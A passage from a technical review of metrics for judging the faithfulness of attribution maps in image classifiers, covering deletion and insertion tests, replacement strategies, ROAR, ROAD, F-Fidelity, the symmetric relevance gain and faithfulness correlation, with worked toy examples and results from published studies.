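The equivalence fails if the replacements differ, as they do in the tests of Petsiuk and colleagues, or if the run stops early. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, to stay close to real pictures. LeRF removal then produces only pictures that are at least 85% intact, while inserting the top 15% produces only pictures that are at least 85% replaced. They describe short MoRF runs as evaluating the high end of a map and short LeRF runs as evaluating the low end.

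### Choices that the basic procedure leaves open

These tests use only the order of the pixels' scores, so scores of 9, 2 and 1 give the same result as 3, 2 and 1. Checking the sizes of the scores requires a different kind of test. The order itself is not always clear from the attribution map.

Many maps contain negative scores, and experimenters can sort pixels by the signed score or by its absolute value. The choice can change the test result. Suppose the model score is 8 for the cat's face alone, 2 for the lead alone and 4 for both together. Occlusion then gives the face +2 and the lead −4. LeRF removal by signed score starts with the lead, and the model score goes from 4 to 8 to 0, which makes the map look good. Removal by absolute value starts with the face, and the model score goes from 4 to 2 to 0, which makes the same map look poor.

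Results also depend on how the software orders pixels with equal scores. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, which can leave large areas of a picture with the same score. If a map of the three-patch cat ranks A first and gives B and C equal scores, deletion comes to either 10 or 14, the best or worst possible result, depending only on whether B or C is removed first.

The order of pixels within a batch has no effect, so the test uses less of the ranking when batches are larger. Samek and colleagues replaced 81 pixels at a time, whereas steps of 10% in a 224 × 224 image replace about 5,000. Larger batches also change what the test measures, because the curve shows only the joint effect of the pixels in each batch.

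Studies also differ in how many pixels they remove or insert before stopping. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, though most use all of them. Stopping early focuses the test on the top-ranked pixels, which are the ones people look at, but it restricts the contexts to nearly full or nearly empty images.

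Finally, the curve can track a probability or a logit. Suppose three classes have logits 10, 0 and 0, so that the first has a probability of 0.9999. If removing some pixels lowers its logit to 5, the probability is still 0.987. The logit curve has fallen by half while the probability curve is almost flat, so a map that ranks those pixels as important gets credit for it only on the logit curve. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises all the logits equally therefore affects a logit test but not a probability test. When results are averaged over images, a few images with large logits can dominate, because logits have no upper limit, whereas probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

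### Protocols in 2026

Papers that propose new attribution methods still rely on these tests. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, present a method for VMamba, an image classifier that scans the picture in four directions and carries information along each scan. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present SEAMS, which searches for a small mask of pixels that preserves the network's output. Their main protocols differ on almost every point:

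| | Kakati and Puhan | Trędowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order of removal | Both orders, by absolute score | Least relevant first |
| Steps | 10% of the pixels at a time | 128 evenly spaced levels, up to 90% removed |
| Replacement | Mean colour, with blur as a second run | Mean of each colour channel |
| Model score | Logit of the predicted class | Probability of the target class |
| Pictures | 1,000 from ImageNet, not used for tuning | ImageNet pictures that the network classifies correctly |

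On the smaller of two VMamba networks, Kakati and Puhan found that a random order gave areas of about 5.5 for both MoRF and LeRF. MambaLIFT reached 3.37 for MoRF and 7.53 for LeRF. Both scores were slightly better than the 3.50 and 7.37 of MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network. Gradient × input hardly differed from random, with 5.40 and 5.51.

On the larger network, MambaLIFT has the better MoRF area (3.85 against 4.00), but MambaLRP has the better LeRF area (7.72 against 7.66). Kakati and Puhan compare methods by the difference between the two areas, and by that measure MambaLIFT is narrowly ahead. With blurred replacement, MambaLIFT loses most of its lead on the smaller network and has no clear lead on the larger one.

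They had also tuned both methods on the mean-colour test, using 1,000 other pictures. Changing one parameter of MambaLIFT from 0 to 0.15 raised its combined score from 2.79 to 4.10, and tuning the corresponding parameter of MambaLRP raised its score from 1.89 to 3.85. Those gains are several times larger than the gap between the tuned methods. Using separate pictures guards against overfitting to particular photographs, but the settings of both methods were still chosen to do well on this test.

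Trędowicz and colleagues report that SEAMS had the largest area on both of their vision transformers. On ViT-B/16, it scored 68.1, compared with 61.9 for DAVE, a gradient-based method. SEAMS also scored highest on an insertion test, which they present as complementary evidence. But this test adds little independent support, because it uses the same replacement and inserts the highest-scoring pixels first, which produces much the same pictures as their LeRF removal. As expected, the top four methods on ViT-B/16 rank in the same order on both tests.

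Their further tests, which fill removed pixels by interpolating from the remaining ones and adding some noise, are more informative. When only the top 10% of pixels stay visible, ViT-B/16 gives the target class an average probability of 74.2% if SEAMS ranks the pixels and 56.4% if DAVE does. Over the full LeRF range, however, integrated gradients come first, with 83.1 against 80.2 for SEAMS. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that methods with signed scores benefit because LeRF removal begins with their most negative pixels, which takes away evidence against the class. In MoRF removal, where lower is better, SEAMS comes fourth with 39.7, well behind the best two methods at 23.2.

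The MoRF result fits the way SEAMS works. In a picture with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, its mask tends to cover only one or a few of them, because those are enough to preserve the output. Removing those first leaves the other strawberries for the network to use. This matches the order A, C, B, which does best at insertion and worst at deletion because it puts the redundant patch last.

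Trędowicz and colleagues also found that longer optimisation can lower the result. On 100 pictures, the probability with the top 10% of pixels visible fell from 79.6% after 50 optimisation steps to 73.1% after 500. They attribute the drop to sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels. When a mask ranks fewer than 10% of the pixels, the rest of the visible 10% must come from pixels with nearly equal scores, so the test partly measures how the software orders them.

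The term "deletion" is now used both for tests where a lower score is better and for tests where a higher score is better. Trędowicz and colleagues report a deletion area in one table, where lower is better because the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a pixel-deletion area in the next, where higher is better because the least relevant pixels are removed first.

Bin Zaqy and Bent apply deletion to networks that predict angles, gaze directions and the orientation of objects rather than class scores. They rank pixels by absolute attribution score, set between 10% and 90% of them to zero, and measure how far the predicted direction turns. A large turn after few pixels are removed takes the place of a fall in class probability.

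Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use pixel flipping to compare networks rather than attribution methods. They trained the same architecture either in the standard way or with a contrastive loss, which makes the network's internal representations of pictures from the same class more similar. For Grad-CAM maps, contrastive training lowered the area under the curve from 0.37 to 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.17 to 0.10 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Lower is better, so they conclude that contrastively trained networks have more faithful explanations, but they concede that these networks may simply respond more reliably to altered pictures.

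That concession weakens the conclusion considerably, because the height of the curve depends on the network as well as on the map. A network that is less confident in every picture has a smaller deletion area even if its map is no better, and the contrastive network was less accurate on the ImageNet subset, at 85.9% against 89.2%. The table from Petsiuk and colleagues shows the same problem. ResNet-50 has better insertion values than VGG16, but VGG16 has the lower, and therefore better, deletion area with every method. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless describe the ResNet-50 values as better and consider this natural for a better classifier. Testing a random pixel order on each network, as Samek and colleagues did, would show how much of such a difference appears without any map.

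## What is put in place of a removed pixel

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a ranking test must fill each hidden patch with something. Setting a pixel to zero makes it black if the network receives raw pixel values, or the mean colour of the training pictures if the software subtracts that mean first. Either way, the network may respond to the resulting flat patch. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave networks pictures made up entirely of replacement content, and for most of the usual replacements the networks still confidently predicted some class.

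The value function v(S) therefore depends on the replacement as well as on the network and the picture. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, write it as an average over possible fillings:

v(S) = E_{z∼q} [ f(x_S, z) ]

Here x_S stands for the visible pixels, z for the content that fills the gaps, and q for the distribution that supplies this content. A marginal distribution supplies content regardless of what is visible, for instance the same region of a random training picture. A conditional distribution supplies content that fits the visible pixels, as inpainting tries to do. These are the main options:

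| Replacement | What fills the gap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, white or the mean colour of the dataset | Creates flat shapes with sharp edges |
| Blur | The same region of a blurred copy | Keeps the coarse colours and shapes of the removed pixels |
| Training-image content | The same region of a random training picture | Adds evidence for other classes |
| Classical inpainting | Colours continued from the edge of the gap | Works poorly for large gaps |
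| Diffusion model | Newly generated content that fits the visible pixels | Slow, and may put the evidence back |
| Dropped tokens | Nothing | Available only in transformers |

Dropping tokens comes closest to actually removing pixels. A vision transformer turns each image patch into a vector, called a token, and its attention mechanism can process any number of tokens, so the experimenter can leave some out. But if the transformer was trained only on complete images, incomplete sets of tokens also differ from its training data.

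### The objection that masked pictures are unfamiliar

A classifier is trained on ordinary photographs, so its training does not determine how it should respond to one in which many pixels have been replaced with grey. If the score falls when pixels are replaced, the cause may be that evidence was lost or that the image is unlike those in the training data, which is called being out-of-distribution.

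Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall because a network is unfamiliar with altered pictures. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

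The classifier's unfamiliarity with altered images is a serious problem for deletion curves. Removing pixels in a random order also produces a steep fall, so a steep fall alone does not show that a map is good. Comparing each map with a random order helps only if unfamiliarity affects all maps equally, and it may not. One map might produce compact holes and another finely scattered grey dots, which damage a photograph in different ways.

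### Retraining on masked pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the unfamiliarity by training for it. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. compute an attribution map for every training and test picture;
2. replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the mean colour;
3. train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures;
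4. measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. The ROAR experiments covered 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes), with five networks trained for each condition. The controls were a random order and the Sobel filter, an edge detector.

Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random order, on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which here averaged the maps of 15 noisy copies of the picture, did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the difference, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered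 across the picture.

They acknowledge two limits of the test. If the same information is available in several places, accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed, so they test several levels of removal. The second, more basic limit is that the test measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the maps explain.

Their toy example shows how much this matters, although they use it to argue for retraining. A linear model classifies examples with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

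But all 16 features in this example also share a source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model relies on the 12 features in this way, so its accuracy falls when they are removed. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using only the remaining four. ROAR correctly identifies the 12 features as dispensable for the task, but a faithful map of the original model should give them weight. Retraining therefore measures which pixels a new network would need, and these can differ from the pixels the original network uses.

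### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining also creates a new problem, since the new network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned this problem, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) worked out how large the effect is.

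Suppose a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The new network then needs only the position of the painted area to answer correctly. Its accuracy stays perfect, so ROAR gives the good map the worst possible result.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reveals about b. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the picture after replacement. Then

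I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered picture. If the removed pixels are easy to spot, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

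In tests of both conditions on CIFAR-10, a network that received only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy for one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network that received the full pictures. When the replacement was the mean colour, a small detector network could tell replaced pixels from original ones almost without error.

Noisy linear imputation is designed to make replaced pixels hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When some neighbours are also missing, the equations for all missing pixels are solved together. The method then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the averaged values.

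With eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, this changed the results a great deal. The table gives rank correlations between the orders in which two versions of the test place the methods:

| Versions compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most- against least-relevant-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most- against least-relevant-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
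| With against without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the replacement was the mean colour, for example, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last of four variants in one removal order and first in the other. With the new replacement, it came first in both. Since retraining now made little difference, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the result ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

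The two removal orders correlate at about 0.6, so they still disagree considerably. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. This is supported by the three-patch cat example, where the two tests conflict because the ears are redundant and not because of the replacement.

### A preference for blurred maps

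ROAD does not remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, began with two ways of removing pixels that use no map at all. One removes random single pixels and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, these were the accuracies of the retrained networks, in per cent:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
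|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Neither contains any information about the network, yet the rectangle looks far better under ROAR because neighbouring pixels are alike. The surroundings of a single missing pixel largely reveal its value, whereas removing a large rectangle also removes all the nearby pixels with similar values.

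Maps that mark compact regions should then also have an advantage. Song and colleagues smoothed finished attribution maps with a Gaussian blur, or replaced each score with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the picture, so neither can add information about the network. Across 81 cases (three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal), blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 and the ROAD result in 78. For unsmoothed maps, the roughness of the mask alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

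This probably explains part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that remove whole objects. The preference for blurred maps may sometimes be justified, however. Smoothing cannot add information, but averaging a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth, and gradient maps are very noisy, so a blurred one may rank the regions better. The random rectangle is the stronger evidence because it contains nothing for smoothing to improve. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the maps alongside any ROAR or ROAD results.

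### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) prepares a trained network for missing pixels by fine-tuning it on pictures with random pixels or patches removed, up to a fixed share β of the picture. Because the masks are random, their shape carries no information about the class. The fine-tuning uses no attribution maps, so the same fine-tuned network can be used for all the methods under comparison.

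The test itself also removes pixels at random. To judge the top s pixels of a map, it removes a random subset of them, reduced where necessary so that the total never exceeds the share β used in fine-tuning. The result is the average drop in accuracy over the random draws. Each pixel is therefore removed together with different pixels from draw to draw, whereas an ordinary ranking test removes it in a single context.

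To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed maps whose order of quality they knew. They took maps from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise, on the assumption that more noise makes a map worse. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order for ResNet classifiers when they removed the most relevant pixels first. Here 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal (the paper uses the opposite sign):

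| Original map and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the least relevant pixels were removed first, all four metrics recovered the order perfectly in every case. So plain removal and ROAR can work well, but they can be badly wrong when the most relevant pixels are removed first. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked noisier maps as better in almost every case. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to information leaking through the masks and to retraining that may not have converged.

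Random partial removal, an earlier metric, uses the same random draws as F-Fidelity but without fine-tuning. It matches F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels at random. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity still reached only 0.60.

Two weaknesses remain. The fine-tuned network is closer to the original than one trained from scratch, but learning to classify images with holes may still change which evidence it uses. Also, if β is small, the cap on removal always leaves much of the picture visible, so evidence with a substitute elsewhere, such as one of the cat's two ears, can look unimportant.

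### Changing pixels slightly

Some evaluations avoid leaving holes in the image. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) use an adversarial attack, which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that most disturbs the network's decision. They then undo the changes pixel by pixel, starting with the pixels that score highest on the map, and record how the probability of the original class recovers. The picture looks much the same throughout. They compared 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and SmoothGrad performed best.

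SmoothGrad is also one of the methods that did no better than a random order under ROAR. The two tests measure very different things. An adversarial change follows the network's gradient, so undoing it shows how sensitive the network is to small changes at a pixel. Gradient methods estimate the same sensitivity, which gives them an advantage in the adversarial test. That test is less informative about what would happen if the pixel's content were missing.

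### Forty set-ups and forty verdicts

Blücher and colleagues accepted that researchers will go on using different replacements and asked how much the choice matters. They built 40 versions of the ranking test from every combination of

- five replacements: the mean colour, content from a random training picture, a single colour sampled from the picture itself, classical inpainting and a diffusion model;
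- four patch sizes, which divided the picture into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches;
- two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training.

On 100 random ImageNet pictures, they used each version to rank gradient saliency with and without added noise, integrated gradients, gradient × input, LRP and a random order. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant patches first and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. Someone promoting one of these methods could have searched for a version that favoured it.

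Their example with three methods shows how complete the reversal can be:

| Place | Training-image content, most relevant first | Training-image content, least relevant first | Diffusion model, most relevant first | Diffusion model, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

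Blücher and colleagues rate the reliability of each set-up with a number R, which they call the reference-out-of-model-scope score. They replace random patches and record the probability that the network still gives to its original class. R is the average of this probability over all shares of replaced patches, from none to all, and over random orders. It equals the area under the removal curve for a random ranking. They regard a set-up with a high R as reliable.

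The diffusion model had the highest scores. Scores fell steeply when the replacement was content from training images, presumably because fragments of other photographs are evidence for other classes. The choice of replacement mattered most, followed by the number of patches and the network, and the shape of the patches mattered least. Simple replacements worked better with large patches, and inpainting and diffusion worked better with small ones. The two ResNets differed strikingly, and the one whose training had included heavily altered pictures predicted the right class with high confidence even when large parts of the image were a flat colour. Whether a grey patch counts as missing information therefore depends on how the network was trained, and a person cannot judge this by eye.

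In a vision transformer, filling in removed pixels with a diffusion model and dropping the corresponding tokens gave very similar scores and similar internal activations. Blücher and colleagues take this as an argument for diffusion, since the two approaches have nothing else in common.

Sorting the 40 set-ups by R grouped similar rankings together. The rankings agreed fully at high R when the most relevant patches were removed first, and agreed best at medium R when the least relevant were removed first. At very low R, a random order beat established methods in both removal orders.

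However, a high R is ambiguous. It shows that the network still recognises the original class, but this can be because the replacement left the remaining evidence undisturbed or because it restored what the experimenter removed. A method that perfectly reconstructed the original picture would be useless for the test, even though it would get the highest possible score.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

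The reliability score also explains why the two removal orders behave so differently. Let A_MoRF and A_LeRF be the areas under the curves for most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal. A useful map should make the first smaller than R and the second larger, so its gains over a random order are

R − A_MoRF and A_LeRF − R

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the first gain can be at most R and the second at most 1 − R. If a few replacements in any order make the score collapse, R is small, and most-relevant-first removal can barely separate good maps from bad ones. The same is true of least-relevant-first removal when R is large, which happens if the score stays high despite the replacements. Consistent with this, the spread between methods across the set-ups had a correlation with R of 0.88 in the first test and −0.92 in the second.

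Adding the two gains gives the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = (R − A_MoRF) + (A_LeRF − R) = A_LeRF − A_MoRF

R cancels, leaving the area between the two curves. The upper limit of this area is 1 for any replacement, and a random ranking scores 0 on average.

With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. Individual scores also varied less. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was 0.0110 for the first gain and 0.0128 for the second, but 0.0005 for their sum. In a final comparison using inpainting and 25 patches, LRP scored 0.35, integrated gradients scored 0.23, and Shapley values, which require far more computation, scored 0.47.

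The three-patch cat shows what the subtraction does when there is redundancy. Summing the scores after each removal gives:

| Order, highest score first | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, ear, fur | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Ear, fur, ear | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Fur, ear, ear | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Average of all orders | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The order "ear, fur, ear", which is best on one test and worst on the other, scores the same as a random order. The difference uses two contexts for each patch instead of one, but the map being tested still determines both.

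The subtraction also does not make the scores themselves independent of the replacement. It removes only effects that shift both curves equally, so if a replacement favours one map over another, the advantage remains. For example, Kakati and Puhan used this difference, and MambaLIFT's lead on the smaller VMamba network still shrank when they switched to blur.

### Removing information or staying realistic

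Picard and colleagues show that the dependence on the replacement arises even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ w_i x_i. Suppose two pixels have weights 1 and 3 and values 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing them with zero lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.6, so the first pixel matters more. The best ranking for zero replacement therefore orders pixels by w_i x_i, as gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all do for this model.

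Now suppose the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. The score changes by w_i/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value. That is 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more. Picard and colleagues conclude that gradient saliency, which ranks pixels by w_i, is now optimal. Their proof seems to reverse the order, since positive noise at a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and starting with the smallest weights gives the lowest deletion area. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking now depends only on the weights, not on w_i x_i. In this model the same ranking is best for deletion and insertion, so subtracting one area from the other cannot remove the dependence on the choice of replacement.

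They also tested real networks with 11 replacements, including several kinds of noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions that keep only part of the picture's frequency content. On a ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the replacement, while the insertion ranking was much more stable.

This stability has a drawback, which Picard and colleagues found by measuring how far the altered picture was at each step from the nearest training picture, as represented inside the network. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from pictures still close to it. The researchers conclude that insertion mainly measures how quickly a map brings the altered picture close to the training data. The paper on the Sobol-based method and *Making Sense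 of Dependence* had both preferred deletion for a similar reason, but the new results show that deletion also has a weakness.

In their view, a good replacement should remove information while keeping the picture similar to the network's training data. None of the usual replacements did both. Those that lowered the network's outputs more also moved the picture further from the training data.

They reject generated content for a different reason, which they illustrate with the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map marks the snow. When the test removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture, so the score doesn't fall and the faithful map fails the test. If the test removes the dog, the model may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". Any replacement that depends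 on the visible pixels carries this risk, including the diffusion model that had the highest reliability scores in the 40 set-ups. Noisy linear imputation is less exposed because it only continues nearby colours, but it can still restore a patch of snow that is surrounded by snow.

They propose computing a separate replacement for each network. An optimiser starts from the average frequency content of the training pictures and searches for a picture that makes all the activations just before the network's last layer zero, so that the network detects no features in it. The resulting pictures look quite different from one network to the next, and they offer a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data than the other replacements do.

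The better compromise does not yet show that the rankings are better. The activations are zero when the picture fills the frame, but a ranking test pastes fragments of it into a photograph, where they form new edges and shapes. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best solution.

They also tested the symmetric relevance gain, with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the conflict with Blücher and colleagues to the earlier study's lack of replacements that remove information effectively. The number of methods may also contribute, since Blücher and colleagues compared six rankings, including the random one, and with twelve methods there are many more chances for closely ranked ones to swap places.

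### Black patches and attention masks in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares replacements in a medical setting. The network is a vision transformer that sorts breast scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. The experimenters ran deletion with four replacements: black and white values well outside the normal range of the scans, the lowest intensity in each scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the removed patches. These are the deletion areas for some of the methods, where lower is better:

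| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across layers.

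The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence is weak for the two best methods. They swap ranks, but they are never more than 0.010 apart, and their confidence intervals overlap with every replacement. The test set had only 116 scans, and the network classified just 57% of them correctly.

The distance from the random order is much more informative. No method beats random by more than 0.009 with black patches, while the best two beat it by 0.176 with attention masking. The experimenters think black patches separate the methods poorly because the patches are unfamiliar, and they recommend attention masking for transformers.

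Grad-CAM's area, however, stays between 0.323 and 0.347, while the area for the random order rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches ruin the prediction so quickly in any order that a good map can hardly do better than a random order, as Blücher and colleagues' limit on the most-relevant-first gain implies. Least-relevant-first removal, or insertion with the same black patches, would leave more room for improvement and might still separate the methods, but the paper reports insertion results only for attention masking.

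## Tests that check the size of the scores as well as their order

Ranking tests use only the order of a map's scores. Several other tests also check the size of the scores by treating them as predictions. If two patches have scores of 3 and 2, removing both should lower the model score by 5. The tests differ in which patches they remove together and how they compare the predicted drop with the actual one.

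### Sensitivity-n

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues started by comparing two attribution maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while occlusion of single pixels did not. When they removed pixels in order of score, the pixels ranked highest by occlusion had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion captures the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients captures the combined effect of many pixels.

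They turned this into a property with an adjustable set size. A map with scores a_i satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i∈S} a_i = v(N) − v(N \ S)

where N \ S is the picture without the features in S. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. When n is the total number of features, the property is the completeness of integrated gradients. The number n also fixes the contexts, because the test uses only coalitions in which exactly n features are missing.

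In general, no map can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n, because one number per feature is too few to describe interactions between features. In the three-patch picture of a cat, removing either ear alone changes nothing, so each ear must score 0. But removing both lowers the model score by 6, so their scores must also add up to 6. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for all n only if the model behaves linearly, and then all five give the same map.

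They therefore measured how closely the two sides of the equation correlate. For each n, from one feature to about 80% of them, they replaced 100 random sets of n features with zero and computed the correlation between the predicted and actual drops, averaged over 1,000 examples. Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, so they recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features and integrated gradients for capturing joint effects.

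### How the number of removed patches reverses the result

Suppose a map gives each of the cat's ears (A and B) a score of 3 and the fur (C) a score of 2. These are the predicted and actual drops:

| Patches removed | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted drop | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Actual drop | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation is −1, the worst possible, when we remove one patch and +1, the best possible, when we remove two. The occlusion map, with scores of 0, 0 and 2, gets +1 when we remove one patch and −1 when we remove two.

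For this picture, the correlation for pairs is always the negative of the correlation for single patches, unless all the map's scores are equal and both are undefined. Removing two patches leaves one, so the predicted drop is the map's total minus the score of the remaining patch. The actual drop is largest when the fur remains. A map therefore does well on pairs if it gives the fur a low score but does well on single patches if it gives the fur a high score, and both results are correct for their own contexts.

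Real networks show a similar dependence on set size. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) trained a second transformer to predict Shapley values, which average a patch's marginal effect over contexts of every size. They call this method ViT Shapley. They ran sensitivity-n at a range of set sizes, using a classifier fine-tuned to handle missing patches. Occluding single patches did best when nearly all patches stayed visible. ViT Shapley did best overall, with its clearest lead when fewer patches were visible.

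### Faithfulness correlation

The test that most papers now call faithfulness correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The experimenter chooses one set size n, draws random sets of that size and computes

corr_{|S|=n} ( Σ_{i∈S} a_i , v(N) − v(N \ S) )

This is the correlation that Ancona and colleagues computed, but at a single n and with any replacement. The choice of n and of the replacement can decide the winner. Bhatt and colleagues report faithfulness only for tabular data. On one set of hospital records, the best of their six methods was different in each of four set-ups:

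| Features removed | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the training average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | DeepLIFT, 0.84 | Shapley sampling, 0.58 |
| 20 | Integrated gradients, 0.68 | Gradient saliency, 0.63 |

DeepLIFT is related to LRP and compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random subsets. DeepLIFT's result fell from 0.84 to 0.43 when the number of features replaced with zero rose from 10 to 20.

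Covert and colleagues instead pooled sets of all sizes into one correlation. On images from ten ImageNet classes, ViT Shapley scored 0.711, SmoothGrad 0.703, VarGrad 0.700 and occlusion of single patches 0.140. But SmoothGrad and VarGrad did not beat a random order in the same paper's insertion and deletion tests, so a correlation of 0.70 seems to mean very little.

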